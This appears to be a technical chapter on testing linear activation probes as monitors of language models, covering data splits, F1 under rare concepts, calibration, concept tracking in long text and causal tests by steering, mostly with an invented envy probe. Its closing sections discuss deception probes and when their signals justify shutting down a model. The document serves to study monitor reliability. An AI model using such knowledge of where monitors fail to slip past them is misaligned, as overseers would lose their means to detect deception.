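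Keeping the best probe from 32 layers counts as 32 attempts, and so does keeping the best from 32 random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that set a probe's starting weights or shuffle its data). The attempts are fully independent only if each has its own test passages. Probes from neighbouring layers, tested on the same 40 passages, will tend to get the same ones right, so the chance of at least one lucky pass is lower than the table shows, but still higher than for a single attempt.

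The layer that scores best may really be better than the others, but its score is also partly luck. Developers usually address this by dividing the data into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for making choices such as which layer to use, and a test set that they use once.

*PRISM* (2026), a study of altering activations in models that use software tools, chooses its layer this way. The researchers trained a probe at every layer on one set of scenarios, then chose the layer whose probe did best on a separate validation set, without refitting the probes. *Why2Speak* (2026) instead chooses the layer by cross-validation, which splits the training data into parts and holds out each part in turn while training on the rest. This uses scarce examples efficiently and keeps the test data out of the decision. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language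 Models* (2026) also chooses a layer by cross-validated AUROC.

The final test set must not be used for any decision about the probe, including the choice of threshold and whether to retrain. If a probe fails the final test and the developer writes better training examples in response, that set has become a validation set, and the next probe needs a new one. Otherwise the developer is retraining until a probe passes the same test.

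When positives are rare, it is hard to spare enough for separate training, validation and test sets. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* used no validation set for its main results, because someone with only a few real cases of misconduct couldn't spare any for validation. It used fixed settings and averaged the results over 5 or 10 random seeds, which avoids reporting only the luckiest seed. Developers who generate their examples have less reason to go without a separate set. A model that can write thousands of passages in an afternoon can also write a new final test set, and most of the work is checking the labels.

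### F1 when the concept is rare

Most tests of generated examples are half positive, but most streams of real text aren't. To see what this does to F1, let p be the prevalence (the share of passages that contain the concept), r the recall and f the false positive rate. Out of N passages, the expected counts are

- true positives: Npr
- false negatives: Np(1 − r)
- false positives: N(1 − p)f

Putting these into F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) and cancelling N gives

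F1 = 2pr / (pr + p + (1 − p)f)

Precision is pr / (pr + (1 − p)f). Recall and the false positive rate each describe only one class, so they don't change with prevalence as long as the passages within each class stay the same. Precision and F1 do change, because as p falls, there are fewer true positives and the extra negatives produce more false positives.

If every negative is unrelated to envy, the hypothetical envy probe has a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.02.

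| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

The same probe would pass a mark of 0.85 at a prevalence of 10% and fail badly at 1%, so a pass mark means little unless the developer also states the prevalence. A low F1 on a realistic stream doesn't make a probe worthless, because the 0.48 in the last column is far above what blind flagging would achieve there.

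Real traffic would also contain passages that show sibling concepts, and the hypothetical probe flags 60% of those. Suppose that 10,000 passages include 50 that show envy and 450 that show a sibling concept.

| Kind of passage | Number | Share flagged | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envy | 50 | 95% | 47.5 |
| Sibling | 450 | 60% | 270 |
| Unrelated | 9,500 | 2% | 190 |

The probe raises 47.5 true alarms and 460 false ones, so its precision is 9% and its F1 is 0.17. Retraining it on hard negatives until it rejects siblings as well as it rejects unrelated passages would cut the false alarms to 199, but precision would still be only 19%, mostly because the concept is rare.

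A probe with 9% precision can still be useful. Reviewers who read the 508 or so flagged passages would find 95% of the passages containing envy after reading about 5% of the text. That may be worthwhile if a false alarm takes someone a minute to dismiss, or if a second model checks each alarm, but it would be indefensible to close the account of every flagged user.

Prevalence can change which of two probes looks better. Suppose an alternative envy probe catches only 80% of envy passages but flags 0.2% of the others. On a balanced test set, its F1 is 0.89 and the original probe's is 0.96. At a prevalence of 1%, the alternative scores 0.80 and the original 0.48. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) shows the same reversal for two classifiers and warns that researchers could choose a prevalence at which their own method scores best.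 It recommends plotting F1 against prevalence instead of reporting a single value.

Brabec and colleagues argue against giving the test set the same prevalence as real traffic, because it wastes labels. At a prevalence of 0.5%, a test of 200 passages would contain about one example of envy, too few to measure recall. It is better to collect enough examples of each class to measure recall and the false positive rate well, and then calculate precision for whatever prevalence the developer expects.

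The error in a measured false positive rate has to be small relative to the rate itself. A rate of 2% plus or minus 2 points could be anything from zero to 4%, which is twice the measured value. Brabec and colleagues prove that if recall and the false positive rate are each known to within a fraction c of their measured values, the resulting range for precision is never wider than c, at any prevalence. To get c down to 0.2 for a false positive rate of 1%, a developer needs about 9,500 negatives. Recall needs far fewer examples because it is a much larger number. For a recall of 0.90, a few dozen positives would be ample by this standard, although a developer would usually want more to measure recall for its own sake.

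The invented envy probe's test falls well short. If the probe's recall is 0.95 and its false positive rate on unrelated passages is between 0.6% and 7%, its precision at a prevalence of 1% is between about 12% and 64%.

### Thousands of probes at once

False alarms also add up across probes. HatCat describes a system that monitors the model's activations for more than 8,000 concepts at once as the model writes. The system reports an intensity for each concept, but a user could set thresholds and count any score above them as a detection. If each of the 7,947 probes in the pack then had a 1% false positive rate, a passage containing hardly any of the concepts would produce about 79 false detections on average, whether or not the probes' errors were independent.

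If the passage contained 10 of the concepts and the probes detected 95% of those, 9 or 10 of the nearly 90 flags would be correct. If the 1% rate applied to each token instead of each passage, a 100-token passage would produce about 7,900 false flags.

For the pack to average fewer than one false flag per passage, each probe would need a false positive rate below about 0.013%. A developer would have to test a probe on more than 30,000 negatives, with no false flags, to bring the upper end of the Wilson interval that low. With 20 negatives, the smallest nonzero rate a test can record is 5%, and at that rate the pack would produce almost 400 false flags per passage.

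The errors would probably come in clusters. In *sumo-wordnet-v4*, another of HatCat's concept lists, 4,102 of the 7,269 concepts are at the most specific of five levels, where closely related concepts are likely to be common. A passage about envy could activate a whole group of related probes, and a user might take their agreement as confirmation when they had all responded to the same broader feeling.

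None of this rules out using one probe from a large pack. Someone who decides in advance to monitor only deception faces only that probe's false alarms. Scanning thousands of scores and treating the most striking one as a finding is a problem, though, because some will be striking by chance.

### Scores that look like probabilities

HatCat calls each probe's output a "probability score", and most probes' scores lie between 0 and 1. A score is a usable probability only if the probe is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of passages scoring about 0.8 contain the concept. A probe can rank passages perfectly without being calibrated. Halving all of a calibrated probe's scores would make the probabilities wrong but leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

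To check calibration, a developer groups the test passages by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its passages that contain the concept. The test set needs to be large enough to fill the groups. If 40 passages are split into ten groups, each group has only about four.

A probe that is calibrated on a balanced test will be badly overconfident when the concept is rare. If the passages within each class stay the same, the correction is simple in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

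corrected odds = original odds × (odds of the concept in use / odds of the concept in the test)

A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. On a balanced test, the odds that a passage shows the concept are 1 to 1 before scoring. If 0.5% of real passages show envy, those odds are 1 to 199 in real use, so the corrected odds for a score of 0.90 are 9 to 199, or a probability of about 4%. For a probe that ends in a sigmoid, the correction adds ln(1/199), or −5.3, to the constant b. This lowers every score without changing the order of the passages, so recall at any given false positive rate stays the same.

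How a probe was trained matters as well as the balance of the test set, because class weights make the probe's scores behave roughly as if the classes were equally common. The linear probes in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* used class weights, which make a few positives count as much in total as 1,750 negatives. Weighting prevents a probe from ignoring the rare class, but it doesn't reliably improve the ranking. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compared weighted and unweighted probes on two safety datasets. On one, weighting slightly improved results when the probe stayed on its original model but made them worse when the probe moved to another model. On the other, weighting lowered average scores in both settings.

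### What to report instead

For a monitor of a rare concept, the most useful single figure is usually recall at a low false positive rate that the developer fixes in advance, such as 1%. A balanced test set doesn't distort this figure, because recall is calculated only from examples that contain the concept and the false positive rate only from examples that don't. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* reports this figure alongside AUROC.

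The developer needs enough validation negatives to set the threshold. With 20, the developer can only guess which threshold would give a 1% false positive rate, and with 100, the choice depends on the one or two highest-scoring passages. If the probe flags 10 of 1,000 negatives in the final test at the chosen threshold, the 95% interval for its false positive rate is 0.5% to 1.8%.

Even when a result of this kind is impressive, whoever decides whether to use the probe needs to see its precision. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, a deception probe that catches 95% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of about 9%.

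For the invented envy probe, assuming 100 test passages of each kind and the mix of 10,000 passages above, a fuller report might look like this:

| Measure | Result | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 89% to 98% |
| False positive rate, unrelated passages | 2% | 0.6% to 7% |
| False positive rate, sibling passages | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| Precision at the expected mix | 9% | 4% to 15% |

The first three ranges are 95% Wilson intervals. The precision range runs from the value given by the worst ends of all three to the value given by the best ends, so it is on the cautious side. It doesn't account for uncertainty in the expected mix, so a developer who doesn't know how common envy is should repeat the calculation for several plausible values. They should also report how many layers, seeds and retraining runs they tried before the final test. If they plan to show the scores to users as probabilities,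 they should add the calibration results at the expected prevalence.

F1 is still adequate for some purposes. Anglin considers summary measures like F1 well suited to choosing settings automatically, where a program needs one number to maximise, but less informative about how a classifier will behave in use. A developer can reasonably use F1 to compare two versions of an envy probe on the same large validation set if the set has roughly the same prevalence of envy and mix of negatives as the data the probe will be used on. F1 can also serve as a final measure for a job such as tagging a fixed archive of essays, if a good share of them are about envy and a missed essay matters about as much as a wrong tag.

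When classes are unbalanced, F1 is also much better than plain accuracy. In one of the validation sets in *PRISM*, always predicting the more common class would have been right 99.92% of the time. A classifier that never flags anything has zero recall and therefore an F1 of zero, however rare the concept is. *Why2Speak*, which studies when a system should intervene, uses F1 averaged over both classes as its main measure and also reports the rates of false and missed interventions. Reporting those two rates takes no extra work, since the developer has already counted the errors, and lets readers calculate the precision for their own data.

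## Checking whether the score follows the concept through a text

All the error rates so far are for whole passages. A monitor often has to score a longer text, such as a conversation or a story that a model is still writing, where envy may take up one sentence in fifty. The score should rise where envy appears, fall where it ends, increase as it gets stronger and stay the same when other things change. This is called tracking, and a probe can fail at it even if it sorts short passages almost perfectly.

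Suppose two probes classify every short passage correctly. On a long story, one scores high only during the envious sentences, while the other's score jumps at the first envious sentence and stays high until the end. Training on short passages does little to favour the first behaviour, because few of them contain envy that starts and then ends. The second behaviour is quite possible, because the last token's activations can reflect everything before it.

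The developer also has to decide when envy ends. If Nadia envies Ben his car and then stirs her coffee, a reader will probably assume that she still envies him. Labeling each sentence on its own would mark the coffee sentence as free of envy, but labeling Nadia's state of mind would not. The developer has to use one rule throughout the test.

### Edits with a known effect

A developer can test whether the score follows the concept by editing a text in a way that should have a predictable effect on the score. These examples are invented.

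| Test | Change to the text | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Add "Nadia looked at Ben's car and thought it should have been hers" to a long story about moving house | Rise in that sentence, then fall |
| Removal | Delete the same sentence from a story that contains it | Stay low where the sentence used to be |
| Intensity | Replace "a little envious" with "envious", then with "sick with envy" | Rise at each step |
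| Minimal edit | Replace "wished the prize were hers" with "was glad the prize was his" | Fall |
| Irrelevant edit | Rename Ben, or turn his car into a boat | Hardly move |

For insertion, the developer scores the story with and without the new sentence and compares the words that both versions share. The words after the insertion are identical, so any difference in their scores comes from the inserted sentence. If the difference lasts for pages, the probe is detecting that envy has come up at some point. Because any new sentence might move the score, the developer should also insert a neutral one in the same place, such as "Nadia looked at Ben's car and noticed that it needed washing." (Words before the change should have the same scores in both versions, since attention only reaches backwards. If they don't, there is probably a bug.)

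The weighted sum, z, is better for comparisons than the final score between 0 and 1, because the sigmoid flattens out at both ends. A rise in z from 0 to 2 takes the final score from 0.50 to 0.88, but a rise from 4 to 6 takes it only from 0.98 to almost 1.00.

Irrelevant edits show how large a change in z must be to count as evidence that the probe responds to the concept. Suppose 95% of irrelevant edits move z by less than 0.6. If removing envy typically lowers z by 3, the probe is responding to envy or something close to it. If removing envy lowers z by only 0.7, the probe is hardly more sensitive to envy than to irrelevant details such as Ben's name, even if some of the edits that remove envy push z across the probe's threshold.

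Intensity is harder to test because a strong feeling can be hard to spot and a weak one can be obvious.

| | Mild envy | Strong envy |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | I'm a tiny bit envious of her garden. | I'm sick with envy over her garden. |
| Implied | Her garden made ours look rather plain, and I changed the subject. | I drove past her garden again last night, with the weedkiller on the back seat. |

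Training on yes-or-no labels rewards a probe for separating the classes, not for ranking the positives by strength. The probe could easily score the passage with a tiny bit of envy higher than the weedkiller passage, because the envy in the first is clearer. A developer should therefore have people rate how strong the envy is in each passage, then compare their ratings with the probe's scores separately for stated and implied envy.

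A probe can also be trained on graded labels. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can learn from such labels and handle numerical attributes, such as those in product reviews, although in the review case it uses the method to change what a model writes.

### The Toronto story test

Abdelwahab and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, tested whether probe scores follow a concept through a text, using 50 stories for each of their four concepts. For each story, GPT-4o wrote three ten-sentence paragraphs without the concept, then added a transition sentence between consecutive paragraphs. Its instructions were to make the concept obvious in those two transition sentences. A judge labelled all 32 sentences separately, and the researchers kept only stories in which the two transition sentences showed the concept and the other 30 didn't.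 They also discarded stories that named the concept.

They scored each story after every word, using probes trained on the short examples. One kind of probe used the last token of the current word, and the other used the average of all the tokens up to that point. To combine the 50 stories, they lined up the sentences by position, averaged the scores at each word and smoothed the result over ten words.

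On layer 13 of Llama-3-8B, the average last-token score for ambition rose above 0.5 in the transition sentences and fell below 0.5 in the paragraphs. The other concepts and models showed similar trends. The averaged-embedding probes did not show this pattern, although they had usually done better on short ambition examples.

A running average dilutes the signal from transition sentences, as averaging diluted the signal from harmful requests in the long prompts to Gemini. As an invented example, suppose that tokens in a transition sentence have a z of 4, all other tokens have a z of −1, and the sentences are equally long.

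| Point in the story | z for the current sentence alone | z for the running average |
|---|---|---|
| End of sentence 10 | −1 | −1.00 |
| End of sentence 11, a transition | 4 | −0.55 |
| End of sentence 21 | −1 | −0.76 |
| End of sentence 22, a transition | 4 | −0.55 |
| End of sentence 32 | −1 | −0.69 |

The running average never gets above zero, so the probe would miss both transition sentences. It also never returns to −1, because the first transition sentence stays in the average. Averaging over the current sentence alone would avoid both problems.

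Abdelwahab and colleagues take the running average's failure as evidence that models do more than a bag-of-words classifier. This evidence is weak because dilution would spoil any average over a whole story. The averaged vectors also came from layer 13, where they already reflect context. A word-count classifier that scored one sentence at a time might have followed the concept well, since the transition sentences were supposed to make the concept obvious. Running such a classifier on the same stories would be a better test.

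Averaging over stories also hides individual errors. Suppose that a probe gives a transition sentence a score of 0.9 in 35 stories and 0.1 in the other 15. The average is 0.66, comfortably above the threshold, but the probe misses the concept in 30% of the stories. If every other sentence scores 0.9 in 10 stories and 0.1 in 40, the average there is 0.26, and the graph looks excellent. But the probe would raise six false alarms per story and find 1.4 of the two real cases, for a precision of 19%. (These figures are invented too.)

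Abdelwahab and colleagues also plotted the distribution of scores in each part of the stories, which shows more detail. They used those plots to choose the layer that tracked each concept best. In Llama-3-8B, that was layer 7 for democracy, 10 for envy, 13 for ambition and 31 for investigation. Held-out accuracy would have helped little, since the ambition probes were almost equally accurate at layers 15 and 32. They chose the layers using the same stories they reported on, so the graphs probably look somewhat better than they would on new stories.

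Another limitation is that GPT-4o wrote both the stories and the training examples, so both may reflect its writing habits. The concept also appears only in transition sentences, which may differ from other sentences in ways unrelated to ambition or envy, such as containing more reflection or a change of scene. Stories with neutral transitions, or with the concept in the middle of a paragraph, would help rule out the possibility that the probe is responding to those differences. For each story, the developer should report how many concept sentences the probe finds, how many other sentences it flags, and how many words it takes to respond when the concept enters or leaves.

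### How much of a paragraph is about a concept

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) used sentences from company reports and news articles rather than text a language model had generated for the purpose. There were 2,000 sentences each for environmental, social and governance topics, and three expert annotators had labelled each sentence as on or off the topic. The researchers trained linear probes on four open models and compared them with several other methods. The table shows the best accuracy for each.

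| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words on a 16-word topic list | 77.1% | 67.0% | 74.1% |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 88.3% | 86.5% | 85.6% |
| Model's own yes-or-no answer | 93.0% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| Classifier on a separate embedding model | 94.3% | 92.5% | 83.6% |
| Linear probe | 95.1% | 92.2% | 86.4% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 95.7% | 93.4% | 89.7% |

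The probes came close to the fine-tuned classifiers, which are language models whose weights a developer has adjusted for the task. For governance, however, the probes were less than a point better than counting words from a list, which scored 74.1%. That score is less impressive than it looks, because the word list found only 7% of the governance sentences and had an F1 of 0.13.

On the same 500 test sentences, the probe was more accurate than the model's own answer in all 12 combinations of model and topic, by an average of 6.1 points. Hazenoot and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information that the answers don't show. That may be right, but the probes were trained on 1,000 labelled examples of what the annotators counted as governance, while the models were given only a short description. The annotators agreed with only about half of the sentences Gemma-4-31B labelled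 as governance, so the model may have applied a broader definition of the topic.

Hazenoot and colleagues tested whether the probes' scores reflect how much of a text is about a topic. They built ten-sentence paragraphs with zero to ten sentences about the topic, making 30 paragraphs for each number. They compared the scores with the number of sentences about the topic using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if both rank the paragraphs in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

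| Method | All paragraphs | Without the all-or-nothing paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.82 to 0.93 | 0.76 to 0.91 |
| Probe with the most accurate way of combining tokens | 0.61 to 0.89 | 0.50 to 0.83 |
| Concept vectors from a nonlinear method | 0.41 to 0.83 | 0.15 to 0.79 |

Each range covers the 12 combinations of model and topic. The right-hand column is more informative, because a method that could only tell a pure paragraph from an empty one would still have a positive correlation in the middle column.

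Averaging worked best here because estimating how much of a paragraph is about envy requires counting every sentence. It failed in the Toronto stories, where the probe had to find the one envious sentence and ignore what came before. If topic sentences have an average z of 4 and others −1, a ten-sentence paragraph with three topic sentences has a z of about 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × (−1) = 0.5, and each additional topic sentence adds 0.5.

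The test therefore measures how many sentences express the concept, not how strongly they express it. Ten mildly envious sentences could score higher than one intensely envious sentence among nine neutral ones. Hazenoot and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check whether the score reflects intensity, because their data has only yes-or-no labels. The paragraphs are also artificial, since they join random sentences from different places.

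Hazenoot and colleagues' setup also differs from ordinary monitoring because they put each text inside a prompt that usually defined the topic and asked whether the text discussed it. A monitor that reads a model's activations during normal use would have to run the model a second time to do this. When the topic was governance, the choice among seven prompts changed the accuracy of last-token probes by 3 to 5 points.

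### When the meaning of a score changes

A probe that tracks a concept through a story may still fail in a long conversation, because the same activations can come to mean something else. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They gave the model each question with both answers and subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one, which should give a positive number.

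After a few exchanges in which the model was playing "opposite day", the probe began scoring wrong answers as more factual than right ones. The probe might have been detecting which answer was expected of the model, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day prompts to its training data. They then replayed longer conversations, including one in which a model ends up describing itself as a god. The new probe still worked on basic science questions, but its scores reversed on questions related to the conversation. A science-fiction story that the prompt clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

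A developer can test whether an envy probe works consistently through a long conversation by putting the same envious sentence and the same neutral sentence at several points, including one during role-play. If the gap between their scores shrinks or reverses, the threshold won't mean the same thing throughout. The result wouldn't show whether the probe is at fault or the model now represents the sentences differently, but a monitor that uses the probe would be unreliable either way.

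### Steering and removing the direction

Unlike the tests so far, which change the text, causal tests change the model's activations to check whether the model uses what the probe detects. A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and the developer can add that direction to the activations (steering) or remove it.

For steering, each activation vector h becomes

h + εc

where c is the direction and ε sets how strongly to push. To remove a direction w, the developer subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

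h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

To test an envy direction, a developer might have the model continue a story that begins "Ben drove up in his new car, and Nadia". Adding the direction should make the continuation more envious, and more so with a larger ε. Removing it should make the continuation less envious while leaving the writing fluent and other emotions intact. The developer also needs to add a random direction of the same length for comparison, because any large change to the activations can alter what the model writes.

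The developer has to measure the effect in the model's writing, because after removal w·h is zero for every text and the probe gives them all the same score, whether or not the model's behaviour has changed. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations*, Diera and Scherp (2026) tested probes for relations between words, such as "dog" and "animal", by deleting or adding small sets of features and measuring the effect on the probe. They say that they make no claim about the model's predictions. Such a test can show which features a probe relies on, but not which ones the model uses.

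### Why a probe's direction mixes in other features

An envy direction often contains something besides envy, which makes a causal test of that direction hard to interpret. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can put weight on a correlated feature even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

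Their proof applies to classifiers that leave the widest possible gap between the classes. This invented example has one feature for envy and one for unhappiness. The last two columns show each passage's distance from the dividing line, which is negative on the side without envy.

| Passage | Envy | Unhappiness | Probe using envy only | Probe using both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint envy, unhappy | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
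| Strong envy, cheerful | 3 | −1 | 3.00 | 1.41 |
| Almost envious, cheerful | −1 | −1 | −1.00 | −1.41 |
| Nothing like envy, unhappy | −3 | 1 | −3.00 | −1.41 |

Both probes classify all four passages correctly. But the closest passages are 1.41 from the line for the mixed probe and 1.00 for the envy-only probe, so training produces the mixed one. Unhappiness gets half the weight because it helps separate the passages closest to the line, even though it predicts the label in only two of the four passages, which is no better than chance.

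Suppose the developer removes this mixed direction from a passage with an unhappiness of 2 and no envy. The result has an unhappiness of 1 and an envy of −1. A story about a sad character would become less sad, and someone who saw the change might wrongly conclude that the model had been using envy.

Kumar and colleagues show that removing further directions doesn't repair the damage and can eventually destroy all the information in the activations. In their experiments on four datasets, removal did more damage to features that were more correlated with the concept. They therefore criticise amnesic probing, a method that removes a property and treats a fall in the model's performance as evidence that the model was using it. The theorem makes the simplifying assumption that each feature has its own separate place in the activations, but the experiments support the same conclusion.

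Later work moved from removing directions to studying the difference between detecting a concept and controlling it (steering). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a family of directions in several language models. In the six main combinations tested, the direction that detected a concept best was never the one that steered it best. Directions closer to the mean difference, the average activation for positives minus the average for negatives, steered better. A probe that steers badly may therefore still detect its concept well.

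Restricting the probe can narrow this gap. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) trained "causal probes" that could use only the directions with the largest effect on the model's later computation. These probes steered the model much better than ordinary probes did. Their median accuracy at detecting concepts was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes. The ordinary probes seem to have got some of their accuracy from directions that predict the label but have little influence on the model.

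Failed steering is also weaker evidence than it seems. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found a direction that identified the truth perfectly in its test, but adding small amounts of it didn't consistently change how often the model answered truthfully. The paper describes this as evidence of "decodability, not causal use". But the model never answered truthfully in that setting before steering, so the test could detect only an increase. The largest of these amounts was also under 9% of the typical length of the activations. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) adds that the mean difference can fail to steer when a concept is present but the direction doesn't line up with the model's output.

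### Does a monitor need causal evidence?

A probe can be a useful monitor even if its direction has no effect on the model's replies. An envy probe that checks users' messages only has to detect envy in those messages, so its error rates on realistic text are enough to test it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) gives an example from medical questions. A probe's confidence had no correlation with the effect of steering (−0.002), and removing the concept lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 points, but the signal was still useful for deciding when the model should decline to answer.

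Requiring a causal effect could even produce a worse monitor, since the causal probes were 3.4 points less accurate than ordinary ones.

The case for causal evidence is stronger when the monitor is used to make a claim about the model itself. Someone who shuts down a model because a probe indicates that it is planning to deceive needs more than a signal that accompanied deception in the training examples. If the model doesn't use that signal, nothing ties the signal to deception, and either could occur without the other in a new situation. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real* (2026) makes the point that a probe can read a variable the model doesn't use.

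But a successful causal test can still support the wrong interpretation. Suppose a deception probe actually detects an instruction to deceive. Adding its direction might make the model act as if it had received that instruction and deceive more often, but the same would happen if the direction represented an intention to deceive. Similarly, adding an envy direction that partly represents unhappiness might produce characters who are both envious and miserable. To interpret these results, the developer would still need to test the deception probe on uninstructed deception and the envy probe on unhappiness without envy.

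For most monitors, it makes sense to start by testing the probe on realistic text, on sibling concepts, and on whether its score follows the concept through a text, because these tests measure the errors that users will experience. Causal tests become necessary if a developer claims that the model acts on what the probe detects, or plans to steer with the same direction. They should measure the effect at several points in a conversation, because Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along one direction can have very different effects at different points.
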